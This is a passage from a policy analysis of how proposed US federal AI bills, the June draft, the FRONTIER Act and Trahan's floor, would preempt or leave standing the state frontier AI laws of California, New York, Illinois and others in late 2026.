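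Mondaq's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* says the task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. These arguments look weak against the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. No federal frontier statute exists for those state laws to conflict with. The commerce argument also became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states.

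The task force's best-known case concerned a different kind of law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued to stop it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Colorado's law was the only state AI law the order named.

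The Justice Department argued that Colorado's AI Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made developers discriminate by protected characteristics and let them discriminate to promote diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Colorado replaced the law on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The administration could fairly count that as a success, but the case set no precedent, and the equal-protection argument would not work against a law on safety plans and incident reports.

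On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the task force's or the commission's arguments as something to watch for.

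Lobbying has worked faster than litigation. On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's frontier bill, HB 286, and called it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter did not bind the legislators, so the administration needed no preemption power to send it.

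Executive Order 14365 also told White House advisers to prepare a recommendation for Congress. The resulting legislative framework, published on 20 March, sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast reports that Schruers welcomed it and warned that overly restrictive rules might invite legal challenges. EPIC said the framework offered little protection and promoted dangerous systems. The framework was a request to Congress, so it didn't displace any state law either.

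### The June draft's three-year freeze

The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June differed by combining limits on the states with federal duties for developers. Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have barred states from passing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would have ended three years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed it.

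The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy. States could still regulate what happened at or after deployment, and their general laws would continue to apply to everyone.

The ban covered every AI model, not only frontier models. A company that fine-tuned a small model to sort insurance claims would have counted as a developer, and no state could have made a special rule about how it did so. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the clause would reach California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. AB 2013 has little to do with catastrophic risk, and the draft's frontier rules would not have replaced it for smaller developers.

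The draft would have affected state laws already in force, because it said that no state could "continue in effect" a law on AI development. Trahan's office said the draft would federalise the frontier laws of all three states. At the least, their rules on safety plans and testing before release would have stopped applying for three years. The Washington Examiner, however, wrote that the draft would not override the state frontier laws.

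House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including Ted Lieu, said it could not be a basis for productive dialogue, Hendrix reports. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze, which they expected the technology industry to "weaponize" in court against state laws.

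### What "new substantive obligations" means

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that followed in July, has a much narrower clause. Section 9 would bar only "new substantive obligations" on risk disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting. California could keep AB 2013, since summaries of training data don't ordinarily concern catastrophic risk.

The bill does not define "new", and the fate of the existing state laws depends on that word.

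| What "new" could mean | State frontier laws already passed | State frontier laws passed later |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted after the federal law | Survive | Blocked |
| More than federal law requires | Survive only where they match federal duties | Survive only where they match federal duties |
| Created by any state law aimed at AI developers | Blocked | Blocked |

The ordinary meaning of the word supports the first row, and so does the sponsors' decision to drop the phrase "continue in effect" from the June draft. A court could conclude that the sponsors meant to leave existing laws alone.

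The sponsors seem to have meant the opposite. The July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at state frontier laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But Congress votes on the bill, not the summary, and some judges give such documents little weight. Courts have often resolved doubts about preemption in a state's favour, but in 2016 the Supreme Court declined to do so where Congress had written an explicit preemption clause.

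Even under the first meaning, some cases are unclear. Illinois passed its law in 2026, but the audit requirement doesn't begin until January 2028. If the FRONTIER Act became law in 2027, a developer could argue that the audit was a new obligation. Any rules New York's regulator wrote after the Act became law would be even easier to challenge. Congress could settle these questions by listing in the statute the state laws it wants to displace.

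Neither the clause nor Trahan's July summary of it gives an end date. The June draft contained the three-year limit that Fiefia criticised in December. He called three years "a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to a clause that would last until Congress repealed it.

The clause would also take effect immediately, although most of the federal duties would start later. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027 and the clause applied to existing laws, California could not enforce its rules on safety frameworks from that day, but developers would not need a federal framework until 1 March 2028. Federal incident reporting might not begin until 28 August 2027, so for almost six months no state or federal frontier law might require a developer to report a critical safety incident to the government. Congress could avoid these gaps by preempting each state duty only when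 the matching federal duty begins.

### What the ceiling covers, and what it leaves open

The July bill's federal duties apply only to frontier developers, but its limits on state law protect anyone who builds, trains or owns any AI model. Company D, the hypothetical company that spends heavily but whose largest model is below the compute threshold, would have no federal duties. If it had no safety plan, no state could require it to publish one. California's legislature has said it might later need to pass laws on smaller developers, and the July bill would prevent much of what it might want to do.

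Incident reporting has the same problem. The July bill's clause on incidents covers reports to government about any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", even if they could not lead to a catastrophe. States wrote their present laws so narrowly that the attack on Hugging Face may have fallen outside them. Under the bill, they could not correct this by requiring developers to report every break-in by an agent. A state could probably still make a developer warn the organisation whose systems its agent had entered, because the clause covers only reports to government.

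Some stricter state powers would survive, because Section 9 does not mention direct safety requirements, such as encrypting model weights or being able to shut a model down. A state could therefore require a particular safeguard but could not require an outside check that the company had installed it. Developers would probably sue, arguing that the safeguard requirement interfered with the federal scheme, and the result is hard to predict. This division of power is odd, since a mandatory shutdown mechanism is a much heavier burden than publishing a safety plan.

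State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they govern how a company treats its employees, which is not one of the three areas. Their survival matters because, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out, the June draft protected whistleblowers across the AI industry and the July bill does not.

### Trahan's floor

Under the floor that Trahan proposed on 19 November, the federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require reports within 48 hours. It is less clear what would happen to a state rule that was neither stronger nor weaker than the federal one, such as Illinois's audit requirement, which closely resembles its federal counterpart.

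If a state law is stricter than the federal law in some respects and weaker in others, which parts stay in force could depend on whether judges compare whole laws or single provisions. The main federal rules on medical records, issued under a 1996 law known as HIPAA, compare single provisions. They let states keep privacy provisions that are "more stringent" and list what qualifies, such as giving patients more access to their own records. A federal law on the largest AI developers could similarly count a state provision as more protective if it shortened a deadline, covered more incidents, gave an auditor more access or required an additional test.

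Congress would also have to decide who compares a state's law with the federal one. If a state needed the commerce secretary's approval, its power would depend on the president's view of state regulation, as California's power over car emissions has. A safer rule would keep a state law in force unless a court found it weaker.

### One invented law under five federal positions

Suppose California passes a law in October 2027 that requires large frontier developers to have an outside organisation test each new model for dangerous cyber and biological skills before anyone uses the model inside the company. Neither SB 53 nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act requires this. The table assumes that any federal law took effect on 1 March 2027.

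| Federal position | Could California enforce its law? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | Yes | Only a court could block it, on constitutional grounds |
| June draft | Not before March 2030 | Testing a model before deployment is part of its development |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No | States could not add duties on assessment by outsiders |
| Trahan's floor | Probably | It adds a safeguard that the federal bill lacks |
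| Anthropic's draft | Depends on its preemption clause | The company has circulated the draft privately |

Whether the June draft would override California's law depends partly on how the state words it. The draft defined deployment as making a model available for use, and did not say that the user had to be outside the company. If internal use counted, California could require an outside test within a week of employees first using a model, and argue that the rule applied only after deployment. The test would come later than the state wanted, but still before most public releases.

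The July bill would block the state law whatever "new" means, because the state law comes after the federal one and goes beyond it. California's law would be more likely to survive if it let developers run the tests themselves. The bill's text seems to allow a state to require in-house tests with private results, because that requirement doesn't involve disclosure, outside assessment or incident reporting. California could therefore require in-house tests but not independent ones, which are more trustworthy.

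A developer could challenge the state law even if federal law set only a minimum standard. Trahan's federal bill would presumably still require ongoing assessment of very large developers, including their internal use of models, and a company could say that this was already more protective than a single test. It could also argue that waiting for outside testers would delay models that its security staff need. The state would answer that an assessor who reports every six months may first see a model long after employees have started to use it.

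Anthropic's draft would override the California law if it reserved the testing of frontier models to the federal government, but not if its preemption clause dealt only with court orders to stop a model.

### What each side would trade

Industry groups mainly want uniformity, and some will accept federal duties to get it. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, which both represent large technology companies, supported the June draft, which required audits and incident reports. Schruers said in December that the goal was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". His group was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill.

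Unions and some safety groups rejected that trade in June. Liz Shuler, president of the labour federation AFL-CIO, opposed any preemption of states' power over AI development. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said restricting the states would be a "generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said the public would lose state protections "for nothing in return". That was unfair, because the draft offered audits that neither California nor New York requires.

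Others changed their minds when the preemption clause became narrower. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, now supports the bill because the July clause covers only catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses. Capitol Releases reports that Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, also praised the narrower preemption and the strong audit provisions but asked for further improvements. These groups seem willing to let federal law override stronger state laws if the federal duties are good enough.

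Given current state laws, the July bill offers a fairly good trade. Californians would lose a rule against false statements about catastrophic risk, which is broader than the federal version, and New York's regulator would lose most of its power to add requirements. In return, developers nationwide would face a yearly audit, minimum standards for safety plans, and a duty to report stolen model weights even if no one has been hurt yet.

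A federal ceiling would do greater harm later, by preventing states from updating their laws as the risks change. Legislators wrote SB 53 in 2025, before AI agents had broken into other companies' systems on anything like the scale of 2026. They can amend it next year, but under a ceiling everyone would have to wait for Congress. The faster the risks change, the more that delay matters, and evidence from the past two years indicates that they change faster than Congress legislates. An end date, as in the June draft, would reduce the danger, as would applying the ceiling only to developers with matching federal duties.

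### Would a floor remove the burden?

A federal floor would remove only the state rules that burden companies least. A developer that has to report to the federal government within 72 hours saves almost no work when California's 15-day deadline disappears. The stricter state rules, which require extra work, would all survive, so companies that object to meeting the demands of several states would still have to meet them.

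A high federal standard would also reduce the burden by giving states less reason to add their own requirements. A legislator who can read a federal audit of a developer may see no need for a state one. All three states with frontier AI laws also let their regulators accept federal incident reports in place of state ones, if the federal rule is strict enough.

Congress could go further by setting minimum safety duties and limiting paperwork. States could require more tests or faster reports, but developers would file everything with one federal office, which would address the strongest complaint about duplication. The July bill already includes part of this system, since it lets state attorneys general sign up to receive federal incident reports.

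This would not help if two states made incompatible demands. One might require a developer to publish its full test results while another forbade publishing details that could help an attacker. Both could claim to be more protective than federal law. Congress could let a company caught in such a conflict follow the federal rule, which would remove the worst case for industry and take little authority from the states.

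Some companies would still prefer a federal ceiling. They often worry most about what a state might require next year, and a federal floor can't prevent new state requirements. Uniform paperwork would not have satisfied anyone who opposed SB 1047 because of its shutdown requirement.

### If the federal government does not enforce the rule

A federal ceiling overrides stronger state protections even if federal officials don't carry out the law that sets it. Under the July bill, officials could leave large parts of the law unused without a repeal by Congress. For example, if the Under Secretary never licensed an assessor, very large developers would never have to hire one, but states still could not require their own assessments.

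The bill does give states a role in enforcement. State attorneys general who sign up to receive reports could sue developers for the same penalties as the US attorney general can, up to $1 million a day. This is a real safeguard because they don't answer to the president.

Federal officials could weaken states' ability to sue, however. The bill allows, but doesn't require, the Under Secretary to write the regulations under which state attorneys general would sign up. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, a developer could argue that no state had validly signed up and that none could sue.

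The US attorney general could also take over a case. Suppose California sued a developer for $100 million because it hid an incident for 100 days. If the US attorney general then sued over the same violation, California's case would stop until the federal one ended. A federal settlement for $1 million might end both. California's case could resume only if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding decision on the merits.

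A court could also strike down some of the federal duties, perhaps for forcing companies to speak in violation of the First Amendment. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls it a "bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive review. The July bill doesn't say whether its limits on states would end if a court struck down those duties.

A federal ceiling on state laws would be much easier to accept if it depended on federal performance. Congress could let state attorneys general sue without signing up first, and lift the ceiling on any subject where federal officials had missed a deadline by six months or a court had blocked the federal duty. An administration that wanted to keep the rules uniform would then have to enforce them.

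### The positions in early December 2026

Obernolte has not accepted Trahan's floor. Saxena reports that in September he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI bill in December. His party loses control of the House in January, and he will then need Democratic help to bring a bill to a vote.

The White House has asked for a light national standard and opposed a frontier AI bill even in Republican Utah. A federal floor would set minimum requirements and let states go further, so Utah could still pass that bill. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it. He will move to the state Senate after beating a sitting senator with 69.5% of the primary vote. The president is unlikely to sign a federal floor without getting something in return, though his own task force is now considering mandatory incident reports.

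The companies differ mainly in how much they fear further state laws. OpenAI has praised the frontier laws of all three states and wants other states to copy them without adding much. A federal floor at about that level would not change OpenAI's current duties, but it would still let states add the requirements OpenAI wants to prevent. Anthropic supported SB 53 and has its own draft federal bill. CCIA has fought state bills one at a time. In May, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the group had asked him to veto.

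The incoming Democratic majorities will probably favour a floor, since Trahan is already writing one and leading House Democrats on AI rejected the June freeze. They have not agreed on who should handle AI. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their authority.

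State politics has moved the same way. In November, Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Several of these states could pass frontier AI laws in 2027 while Congress is still negotiating. Companies would then have a stronger reason to want a federal ceiling, and more states would have their own laws to defend.
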